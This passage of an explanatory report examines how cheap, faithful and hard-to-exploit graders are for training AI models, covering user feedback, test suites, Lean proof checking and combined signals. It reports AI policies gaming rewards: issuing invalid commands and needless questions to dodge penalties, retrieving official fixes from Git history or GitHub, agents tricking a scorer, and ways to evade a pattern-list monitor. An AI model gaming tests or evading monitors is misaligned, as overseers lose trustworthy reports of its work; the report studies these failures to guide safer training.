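Software developers can often check an answer by using it, and their next message may show what they found. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 conversations between senior engineers at its own company and a coding assistant. A language model, Qwen-Plus, classed 76.6% of the engineers' messages after the opening requests as neutral, 20.0% as negative and 3.5% as positive. The team attributes the imbalance to engineers complaining about errors but moving straight on to the next request when things go well.

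The team trained a model on these conversations with a version of KTO, treating positive and negative replies as ratings of the work that preceded them. For comparison, it trained another model to imitate all the assistant's work equally. The model trained with ratings solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 54.2% for the imitation model, and 28.1% compared with 14.8% on an internal benchmark. Leaving out the work that engineers had disliked, without otherwise using the ratings, lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, probably because even rejected work contains much worth learning.

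A language model, Qwen-Plus, produced the labels, but much of the information in them came from the engineers, who knew what they wanted and could see whether the code worked. Qwen-Plus had to quote the words in a reply that justified each label, and to choose "neutral" when in doubt. Its task was to interpret an engineer's verdict, which is easier than judging the code. It also recorded whether it judged each engineer's criticism to be fair, but the training formula uses only the engineer's attitude. Discarding the complaints it rated unfair would replace the engineers' judgment with the model's.

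The labels can still inherit mistakes from both sources. If an engineer asks for the sorting function from the earlier example and doesn't notice the missing Smith, they may reply "great, now add a search box". Qwen-Plus would correctly label that reply as positive, and training would reinforce the faulty function. A policy could also learn to write in ways that elicit friendly replies. The Qwen Team's experiment can't show how likely this is, because it used a fixed set of past conversations, so the policy couldn't adapt to the engineers' reactions.

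Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups after this training, and that 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the code. The model also learned two exploits. Because Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, the model issued such commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also asked unnecessary questions to avoid risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

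Both exploits took advantage of the rules that turned users' behaviour into a reward, not of mistakes in the users' judgment. Cursor found the exploits and changed the rules. Its engineers argue that real users make reward hacking easier to notice, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it.

### Experts with time and tools

None of these studies trained a policy on verdicts from experts who had enough time and the right tools. Wen and colleagues describe such review as too expensive for large-scale training. They also did not vary their raters' skill or time limits, so it is unclear from their results whether a professional programmer with a whole afternoon would have accepted 48% of the wrong programs or 5%.

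In their study, policies trained on the exact answers became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled raters far less often. In the reading task, people without time limits had chosen those answers before the policy wrote anything, so its arguments could not sway them. Developers can use experts this way whenever a task has a fixed answer. For a legal memo or a web page, the expert has to read what the policy wrote, so the policy can influence the verdict.

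The GPT-4o testers noticed that something was wrong with a model that users liked, though none of them explicitly identified the flattery. However, the model had not been trained on their verdicts. Reviewers may be good at spotting tricks that a model learned from another grader, yet miss tricks it learned from the reviewers' own mistakes.

The Qwen Team's description of expert review as robust is therefore plausible but largely untested. Experts can run programs, look up sources and change their standards when they notice a trick, none of which a fixed reward model can do. To test whether expert review is robust, researchers would have to train a policy on expert verdicts, then have a second panel with more time check the results. At the lawyers' lower rate, 128,000 comparisons would cost about half a million dollars. Training on a cheaper reward model would be a less direct test, because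 the policy might exploit that model's errors instead of the experts'.

A smaller experiment would be affordable. Experts could score 16 answers to each of 100 questions for about $16,000 at the same hourly rate, and a second panel could check whether the top-scoring answers were better. Choosing the best of 16 is mild optimization, with a KL divergence of about 1.8, so the experiment could reveal weaknesses that ordinary answers exploit by chance, but not tricks that a policy would discover only after thousands of training steps.

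## Studies of training on real test suites

A test suite checks code by running it, so a persuasive explanation can't change the result as it can sway a human rater. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team calls unit tests "relatively robust". But the suites that developers train models on have gaps, and a wrong program that passes because of a gap will pass every time the policy writes it. These errors don't average out over a training run as random errors do.

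### Three tests per task or a hundred

In a July 2026 study, Zhang measured how such gaps affect a policy. The tasks came from MBPP, the set of Python problems that Plesner and colleagues also used. A later project, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task to the original three or so. Zhang trained some policies on the original tests and others on the extra tests alone. Both groups otherwise had the same starting model (Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters), 250 tasks, 400 steps of GRPO and five random seeds. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both groups on 292 new problems.

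Zhang preregistered the main analysis before collecting the data, aiming to rule out a loss of 1.5 percentage points or more. After 400 steps, the policies trained on the weak tests were 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because both groups improved by only about two points on average across the new problems, so a loss of 0.74 points would be more than a third of the gain. The damage may also be uneven. On new problems whose original tests were weak, the policies trained on weak tests ended 1.60 points behind, but another model showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction.

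The weak tests had a much clearer effect on the training reward, which was 8.37 points higher than with the extra tests. A developer who relied on that reward would have overestimated the policy's ability.

During training, about 15% of the programs that passed the weak tests failed the extra ones. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these programs from the main model and found real bugs in 47.57% of them, with an interval of 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed for other reasons, such as an extra test that rejected correct code. The estimate started at 69% and fell as the audit found more failures of this kind. For two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%, though the second figure comes from a less thorough audit.

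A check before training predicted where the weak tests would reward wrong code. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per task and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the same share during training. On the tasks the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

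Running 4,000 short programs takes very little compute, but the check requires the extra tests, and a developer who already has those can train on them instead. The check is more useful when thorough tests are too slow to run at every training step, or for deciding which suites to repair first. About half of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests came from 18 of the 250 suites.

### Old mistakes rather than new tricks

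The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within chance. If the policy had learned to exploit the gaps, this share should have grown. By contrast, when Egashira and colleagues built artificial errors into their checker, policies learned to trigger them until the checker accepted nearly everything.

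Zhang's explanation is that training selects among mistakes the untrained model already makes. Some of these mistakes pass the weak tests, so training rewards them along with the correct programs. To test this, Zhang looked for 11 recurring errors in the untrained models' programs that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of the 11, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common in these programs as in the same kind of program from trained policies. The trained policies also had not settled on a single buggy program that earned reward. On the task with the most persistent error, all 55 buggy programs were different.

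GRPO's formula helps explain why the errors persisted without spreading. Suppose that, of eight programs for one task, three are correct, one has a bug that the tests miss, and four fail. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the buggy program gets a push of +1, the same as each correct program. Wrong code gets all of the positive push only when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program.

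A bug of this kind is also specific to one task. If a function mishandles empty lists and the task's three tests never use one, the bug earns a reward there but may earn nothing on the next task. By contrast, the word "python" in Egashira and colleagues' experiment worked on every question, so each success reinforced the same habit.

Zhang also ran the other two models for 800 steps and again found no growth. The data were good enough to rule out a substantial rise for one model, but for the other, the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points. These runs reused the same 250 tasks, so they provide little evidence about longer or harder tasks.

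### Weak tests on longer tasks

Weak tests appear to do more damage when a policy repairs whole software projects, where it can go wrong in more ways. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,861 repository tasks that had passed the usual validation, which requires the tests to fail before the human fix and pass after it. An AI agent judged the tests too loose for 5,351 of the tasks (30%), typically after writing a plausible but wrong patch that earned full reward. One task was to write a function that inverts black-and-white images. Its only relevant test called the function but ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed.

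An AI agent then strengthened the tests, adding only checks that followed from the bug report or from the project's established behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. The model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the one trained with the originals never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. The untrained model scored about 47%, so training with the original tests also improved performance.

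Judged by the training records alone, the policy trained on the original tests would have looked better. By step 250, it had solved 40.9% of its tasks in all eight attempts of a group, compared with 29.0% for the policy trained on the stronger tests. Some of those apparent solutions were probably patches that didn't fix the bug.

The gap of at least 3.6 points is far larger than Zhang's 0.20, but the two experiments used different mixes of tasks. Every task in this comparison had tests that an agent had judged too loose, whereas Zhang's check flagged only 77 of 250 tasks. Liu and colleagues also report that most of their comparisons used only one run per condition, so chance may account for part of the gap.

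Studies using programming contest problems also favour better tests. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports that they helped a model with 32 billion parameters. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) reports that they helped a model with 4 billion, which kept improving for longer on medium and hard problems.

### Looking up the fix

Most repository tasks come from bugs that somebody has already fixed. Projects usually store every past version of their code in a system called Git. If the copy used for training contains versions from after the bug was fixed, a policy can find the official fix with a single command, without a network connection.

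Liu and colleagues left this route open in a run with a 9-billion-parameter model. At step 10, about 5% of rollouts looked at versions later than the starting one. By step 200, 99% did, and the lookups added 0.30 to average reward. In this run the policy did learn to hack, because training reinforced a rare behaviour that raised reward.

Other developers describe similar problems in their own training:

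- *Maco-RL* (2026) describes policies that copied finished code from a leftover build folder.
- *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 60 training environments gave the model some form of the reference answer. After the developers removed the later history from one set of tasks, 24 of 66 audited sessions downloaded the project or the fix from the code-hosting site GitHub.
- The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) recounts how new methods appeared in the later stages of training, such as reconnecting the local copy of a project to GitHub.
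- *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a deliberate search for exploits. It found many that the developers had not seen during training and that their clean-up procedures did not cover.

Developers choose what to publish about their own training, and most of these accounts give no overall rate, so they can't show how common the problem is.

Access to the answer doesn't necessarily raise a model's score. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a model trained without access to Git commands, whose score fell from 61.4% to 58.4% when it could use them during evaluation. The model tried to look up fixes but wasn't good at it, presumably because training had never rewarded the attempt.

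### The Qwen Team's monitor

Before training, the Qwen Team removed later versions from the project histories and disabled the network for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review of the policy's attempts still found that 4.32% retrieved a published solution. These attempts passed the tests 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts. Attempts that altered the testing setup passed 41.47% of the time. These differences in pass rate are only correlations, since a policy may try different tricks on easy and hard tasks.

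The team then trained the model Qwen-Turbo with and without a monitor. The monitor logs the commands, web requests and file edits in each rollout and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix on GitHub. A match reduces the reward. At regular intervals, an AI reviewer examines a sample of recent rollouts for new tricks, and the team adds recurring ones to the list. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

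| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total fell by 7.7 points. A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the policy trained without the monitor.

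The rise in clean passes is harder to interpret because the monitor used to identify them was also used in training. A policy can avoid the penalty by giving up lookups or by finding a kind that isn't on the list, and its passes count as clean either way. The regular reviews make the second outcome less likely but can't rule it out.

The measure can also understate what a policy can do, because it counts every flagged pass as a failure, even if the policy could have fixed the bug unaided. An audit by Cursor, which Liu and colleagues summarize, suggests that this error is large. One leading model passed 87.1% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, but 63% of those passes used a retrieved fix, so counting only the rest would give it a score of 32%. When Cursor blocked both the network and the project history, the model scored 73.0%, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes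 it had looked up.

If the same were true of Qwen-Turbo trained without the monitor, its score with lookups blocked would be about 62% (40.22% plus three quarters of 28.57%), no worse than that of the monitored policy. This estimate may be too high, because a policy that looks up fixes throughout training gets less practice at working them out. In the Qwen Team's training curves, clean passes fell sharply late in the unmonitored run. The policy may have been losing skill or looking up fixes it could have worked out. Evaluating both policies with every lookup blocked would distinguish these explanations.

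### Why the results differ

Zhang's policies were small, wrote short functions and had no tools, so they could not look up answers. A policy that repairs a repository can run dozens of commands, any of which may reveal the fix. Once it finds a way to get the fix, the same method works on every task where the fix is accessible.

Model strength matters too. In an evaluation that left the history and network open, Liu and colleagues found that a model with 27 billion parameters exploited them in 19 of 60 attempts, while one with 9 billion did so much less often. Yet in training, a 9-billion-parameter model learned within 200 steps, half the length of Zhang's main runs, to search the history in almost every rollout. Access to the answer therefore seems to matter more than a very large model or a long run. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, for example by giving Zhang's small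 models a searchable folder of solutions.

Leading models may take shortcuts before any training on the task at hand. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted optional shortcuts in data-analysis tasks, and seven leading agents took them in 57.1% of runs. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents worked together for days in July 2026 to trick the automated scorer during an evaluation, not training. The report summarizes an August investigation by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research.

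### A correct patch can earn a misleading reward

When a policy copies the official fix, the tests correctly accept the patch, because it works. But the developers wanted a model that can fix bugs nobody has fixed yet, and copying doesn't teach that, so the test result is misleading as a reward. Adding more tests would not help, since the official fix would pass those too. The developers have to block access to the official fix or check how the policy arrived at its patch.

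The Qwen Team's rating of tests as "relatively robust" fits the evidence so far when the policy can't access the answer. In both Zhang's and Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on weak tests still improved, whereas training against some LLM judges and learned graders made policies useless. But when policies could access the answer, the same kind of tests rewarded a shortcut until nearly every rollout used it. The rating therefore applies to tests combined with a sealed environment, a monitor or both.

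Those protections add to the cost per label because someone has to find the leaks in each collection of tasks and a monitor has to process every rollout. Sealing can also break the tests. Liu and colleagues had to drop 9 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because their tests needed the internet. In one of their earlier runs, nobody noticed for 240 training steps that project history was not being removed.

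Learning to hack tests may also make a model behave badly outside the task. Zhang cites Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production coding environments as evidence that a model that learns to hack can become broadly misaligned, acting against its developers' intentions in other situations too. Zhang adds that the bugs in the MBPP experiment were honest mistakes and didn't involve the cheating behind Anthropic's result. A policy that searches for the official fix or edits the tests is closer to the case Anthropic studied. Comparing scores on new coding problems, as Zhang and the Qwen Team did, would not reveal this kind of misalignment.

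## Case reports from formal proof checking

A formal proof covers every possible input to a program, whereas a test suite covers only the inputs someone wrote down. A computer can check the proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. This makes formal proof checkers the strongest candidates for a grader that is cheap, faithful and hard to exploit, although the Qwen Team's three cases don't include them.

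### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in an exact language. Lean is a widely used one, and its main library, Mathlib, contains 2.5 million lines of definitions and proved theorems.

The user first writes the claim as a formal statement. For example, "the sum of two even numbers is even" becomes "for all natural numbers *a* and *b*, if *a* = 2*k* for some *k* and *b* = 2*m* for some *m*, then *a* + *b* = 2*n* for some *n*." The proof supplies *n* = *k* + *m* and cites a library theorem to show that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*). A small program called the kernel then checks each step, confirming that the cited theorem, applied to these numbers, gives this equation and that the equation has the form the statement requires. If the proof had supplied *n* = *km*, the two sides would not match and the kernel would reject it.

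Lecture notes by Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Only the kernel's check affects the result. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this design suits language models well because the checker rejects any nonsense they produce and they can try again.

Checking is also cheap. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. At 5 cents per thread-hour, that costs about 1 cent, or less than a thousandth of a cent per 1,000 lines. Lean must first break the written proof down into elementary steps, which usually takes longer than checking them.

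### A sorting function that returns nothing

A checked proof establishes a statement as written, which may not be what its writer meant. In the earlier sorting example, a specification required only alphabetical order, so a function that always returns an empty list satisfied it. The proof takes one line, because an empty list has no two records in the wrong order.

A function that sorts also meets the specification, but its proof is longer, so early in training the policy will probably fail to prove it far more often. If the empty-list function is the only one of 16 rollouts to pass, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. The flaw therefore lets a useless program pass, and training favours that program because it is also the easiest to prove.

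The remedy described earlier adds a second clause requiring the output to contain exactly the input records. This clause allows the two Smiths to appear in either order, so it doesn't reject good programs for an arbitrary choice, as overly strict tests do.

The specification still has gaps. If "alphabetical" means the order of the computer's character codes, Álvarez comes after Zimmerman. A function that tries every possible ordering until it finds a sorted one would also meet the specification, even though it might have to try about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings for 20 records. The developer can add clauses about accents and speed, but not about how easily a colleague can maintain the code.

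Developers can find the most obvious gaps in a specification by submitting deliberately useless programs before training. A program that always returns the same value would have exposed the gap in the earlier specification, which required only a result of zero or more.

### When the formal statement doesn't match

Mathematical statements can go wrong in the same way. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the Xena Project blog on formalizing mathematics, gives a plausible Lean version that is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A policy could never earn a reward for proving this version, so the mistake would waste computing time but wouldn't teach the policy anything bad.

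A statement that is too weak does more damage. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Karazoupis built a misleading version using Lean's subtraction of natural numbers, which gives 0 whenever the result would be negative. In this version, the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, although that solution was wrong for 999,997 of the 999,998 even numbers tested. Karazoupis planted the flaw on purpose, so the experiment can't show how often such flaws occur by accident.

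In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematics papers, which give some idea of how often formal and informal statements differ. The Xena Project counted 290 results that came with Lean code, and for around 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code covered every main theorem, so the 13% measures incomplete coverage more than failed translation.

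Smaller audits found similar mismatches. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, reports that six kernels accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, but thirteen statements on its pages claimed more than the files prove. *KAPPA* (Xiao Wang, 2026) describes software that uses language models to translate the proofs in statistics papers into Lean, and compares each formal statement with the paper before proving it. In three published papers with known errors, the software found the error at the right step. The same model, using Lean without this software, reported some results as proved when it had proved only narrower versions.

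A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. If the Lean statement is right, the theorem is true even if the written argument has a gap, so the mismatch matters for training only if the developer wants to reward writing correct papers and not just proving theorems.

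Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem, including deciding whether a program stops. Like Rice's theorem, this result concerns a method that must work in every case, so it doesn't prevent an expert from checking a single statement.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

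Checking the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis did not require reading the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces Mathlib's version, which amounts to one sentence: for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. The negative even numbers are already known zeros. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes 1.

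Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports that Mathlib already had a formal statement of the hypothesis. This was long before any proof existed, so nobody could have written the statement to fit one.

The communities then confirmed three further points:

- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
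- **It proves the right statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's definition and found them identical.
- **The proof is valid.** Several kernels accepted an exported copy, which kept them out of reach of any malicious code in the source files.

Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out cheating by declaring the desired conclusion as an axiom.

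The fastest kernel took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, and another took just under 28 minutes on 80. At 5 cents per thread-hour, these checks cost about 17 cents and $1.85. Compiling very large proofs takes more resources. When the Xena Project's author tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to provide a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

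Some of Sutherland's checks initially failed for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. One checker reached its step limit on 5 of the 175,187 files and accepted them after the limit was raised. In training, a limit like this would produce false negatives.

People took longer to understand the proof than the kernel took to certify it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide written with several AI models. Its 22 November version still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. A reward based on a kernel's check can therefore go to a proof that no person yet understands, and it doesn't increase when the proof is made easier to understand.

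Few major theorems have statements this easy to check. The Xena Project blog describes the AI company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

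### Bugs in the checker

Kernels are programs, so they can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. This bug made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

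A week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, also accepted the proof, because of a different bug. The proof's error was in a place that Lean's kernel didn't check, and the proof used an expression that that version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. Lean's developers released a fix for their kernel an hour after receiving a report that isolated the problem.

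If a training run had used the faulty kernel, a policy that found the bug could have earned full reward on every task. But Kumar's example didn't come from a training run, so it can't show how likely a policy is to find such a bug through trial and error.

Software around the kernel can also mislead a grader. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a fault in Lean's text-handling code, outside the kernel, that made a nonsense proof appear checked on screen. Graders can reduce this risk by exporting each proof and running separate kernels on it.

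Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that its checking method is consistent if the set theory used in the proof is consistent. A bug in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche, so the developers also made a Rust version, which is unlikely to share such a bug.

On Mathlib, con-leche checks the same statements as the official kernel with 31% fewer processor instructions, and it is probably harder to exploit. This is evidence against a strict trade-off between low compute use and robustness, at least for this kind of grader.

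### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

Until recently, the main obstacle was the effort of writing proofs. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, has 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code and took 20 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 4.6 hours per line of code. The ratio of proof length to code length varies between projects. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler.

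AI models now write much longer proofs in far less time. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days with limited human guidance, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

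| Project | What the proof covers | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | How an operating system's core behaves | 200,000 lines | 20 person-years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One theorem | 13 million lines | 11 days |
| 123 libraries | Absence of crashes, within limits | About 180 million lines | A few weeks |

The times aren't directly comparable, because seL4's figure measures human labour and the others measure calendar time. The library proofs also cover much less of what each program should do.

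The specifications for Claude's no-crash proofs came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each test program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. The libraries may still have other bugs. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors instead. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presents a similar proof for x86, covering a single program.

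The project was still useful. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

"Does not crash" means the same for every program, so nobody had to write a separate specification for each library. The same generality makes it a poor reward for writing new code, since a program that exits immediately never crashes. This matters less for existing libraries, but if a model may also change the code, the proof can't show that the model kept every feature.

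Such a proof also wouldn't reveal the missing Smith record. The sorting function that loses it runs without crashing but breaks a rule that nobody wrote down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls errors like this logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect.

### Who writes the specification

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that specifications become the bottleneck as proofs become cheaper. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the cost of labels supports their claim. If an expert paid $100 an hour needs 15 minutes to check a specification, that costs $25 per task, or 39 cents per label when spread over 64 rollouts. Running the kernel on a short proof costs a tiny fraction of a cent. Specifications that need thousands of lines of new definitions would cost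 far more.

For some tasks, a program can generate the specifications. In *lf-lean*, Theorem Labs had AI translate material from Rocq, another proof assistant, into Lean. People define once what counts as a faithful translation, and a generator applies that definition to each new item. In the formula for cost per label, this moves the cost of specification from the per-task term *b* to the one-time term *B*. Theorem Labs, which has a commercial interest in the method, claims a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification.

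Public standards can serve the same purpose. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux version of zlib, a program for compressing data, follows the published standard for its file format. An AI has also translated zlib into Lean and proved the translation correct for every input, according to de Moura's slides, *Lean* (2026).

Proof checking therefore suits theorems stated in well-tested definitions, translations between formal languages, and software with an exact standard to meet. In these areas it can come close to having all three properties, provided someone has checked the statements and the grader runs more than one up-to-date kernel. If a proof is already in a library, the developer also has to stop the policy from copying it, as with published software fixes.

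Most professional work has no such definition of success. A specification for a good legal memo, a helpful reply to a patient or an attractive web page would have to settle questions on which experts disagree. The HealthBench physicians, for example, disagreed in more than a fifth of cases. Even a mathematician can't specify in Lean that a theorem should be interesting or an explanation clear.

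## Trials of combined signals

For tasks without an exact definition of success, a developer can combine graders, for example by paying for accurate labels only where a cheap grader is likely to fail.

### An exact grader for some of the steps

Egashira and colleagues built false positives into an arithmetic checker. Some stalled learning, and others destroyed the policy's ability to do the sums. In a further experiment, the researchers switched to the exact checker at regular intervals.

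Where the flaw had caused only a plateau, exact grading on one step in ten kept the policy improving, though more slowly than exact grading throughout. Where the flaw had caused a collapse, exact grading on one step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, while exact grading on one step in two prevented it.

If these runs had the usual 500 steps and 128,000 labels, using exact labels on one step in ten would require 12,800 of them, and using them on one step in two would require 64,000. Exact labels for sums cost almost nothing. If each label instead cost $4, the lower price of a lawyer's comparison, the totals would be about $51,000 and $256,000, compared with $512,000 for exact labels on every step. If people needed a day to label each batch, exact labels on one step in ten would delay the run by 50 days instead of 500.

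Most policies kept using the trigger, but learned to combine it with correct sums. Once the faulty checker accepted everything, it gave every rollout the same reward, so the policies learned only from the exact steps. A developer would therefore want to know how well a policy does after 50 exact steps alone, since many of the other 450 may add little except computing costs.

GRPO's formula suggests that exact labels have to arrive while the policy can still do the task. If a policy gets only 1% of sums right, a group of four rollouts contains a right answer about 4% of the time. In every other group, the exact checker gives all four rollouts a zero. GRPO scores each rollout relative to its group's average, so the policy learns nothing from those groups.

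The exact checker also measured success in this experiment. Human experts in its place would make errors of their own.

### Sending selected cases to people

A developer could also send people the individual cases where the cheap grader has the lowest confidence. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid mathematics grader that worked similarly, in which a small language model rechecked only the answers that a set of rules had rejected.

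Suppose an LLM judge costs 3.2 cents per label and passes the 5% of cases it is least certain about to a lawyer at $4 each. The average cost is 23 cents per label, so 128,000 labels cost about $30,000, compared with $512,000 if lawyers labeled them all. If the judge is wrong about 10% of outputs, the lawyers can at best halve the error rate, and only if the judge was wrong about every case it passed to them.

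Those cases may not include the errors that a policy learns to exploit. A judge that accepts any answer citing a made-up expert review may be completely confident when it does. To find such errors, the developer also has to send people a random sample of rollouts. If 5% of the 256 rollouts per step use the exploit, a 1% sample will include one about once every eight steps. The sample costs about $5,100 over the whole run at the lawyers' rate.

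Cases that are hard for a judge are often hard for people too, as borderline biopsies are for pathologists, so one person's verdict may be little better than the judge's. Routing cases to people should help most when they have knowledge or evidence that the judge lacks, and least when the case is a close call.

### A judge that uses the web page

Developers can also give the judge better evidence. To replace its judges of code and screenshots, which had rewarded ever longer code, the Qwen Team built an interactive judge. *The Verification Horizon* describes its three stages:

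1. A language model reads the criteria and a description of the page, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A program carries out these actions in a real browser and records what happens.
3. A judge model scores frames from the recording, together with the code, against the criteria.

Reinforcement learning with this judge as the reward led to higher test scores than with the earlier judges, and code length stayed stable. This judge was therefore harder to exploit, at least in the way policies had exploited the others.

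The team also used the judge to select pages from four attempts per task, then fine-tuned a version of Qwen-Plus on the selected pages. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 on a human-graded benchmark and from 1,509 to 1,545 on an automated one. Both comparisons are with the model before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the gain came from having the judge use the pages. A judge that saw only code and screenshots might also have selected useful examples.

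The automated benchmark uses chess-style ratings, in which a 36-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons. Repeating parts of the evaluation five times moved a model's rating by as much as 30 points, so the result from human graders is the stronger evidence.

The Qwen Team doesn't report how much extra compute its method uses, but each label requires two model calls and a browser session instead of one model call. The animation judge described earlier, which also ran the code, roughly doubled the time per training step. The team rejected using an agent that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last, as too compute-intensive and too unstable. Its method instead plans all the actions in advance, so if a click opens an unexpected dialog box, the remaining actions may fail even though the page works.

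### Filtering tasks and outputs

Better graders don't help if the task itself is faulty. The Qwen Team uses an agent to judge training tasks. It explores a project's code and runs commands before deciding whether the instructions are clear and the tests match them. The version that checked tests best was given worked examples and the official fix, and its verdict was the majority of three votes.

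Compared with human labels, the agent's precision on matching tests was 76% (the share of tasks it approved that had matching tests), and its recall was 87% (the share of tasks with matching tests that it approved). These percentages imply a small sample, in which the agent approved 41 of 47 tasks with matching tests and 13 tasks whose tests didn't match. On the clarity of instructions, its precision was 100% and its recall was 83%.

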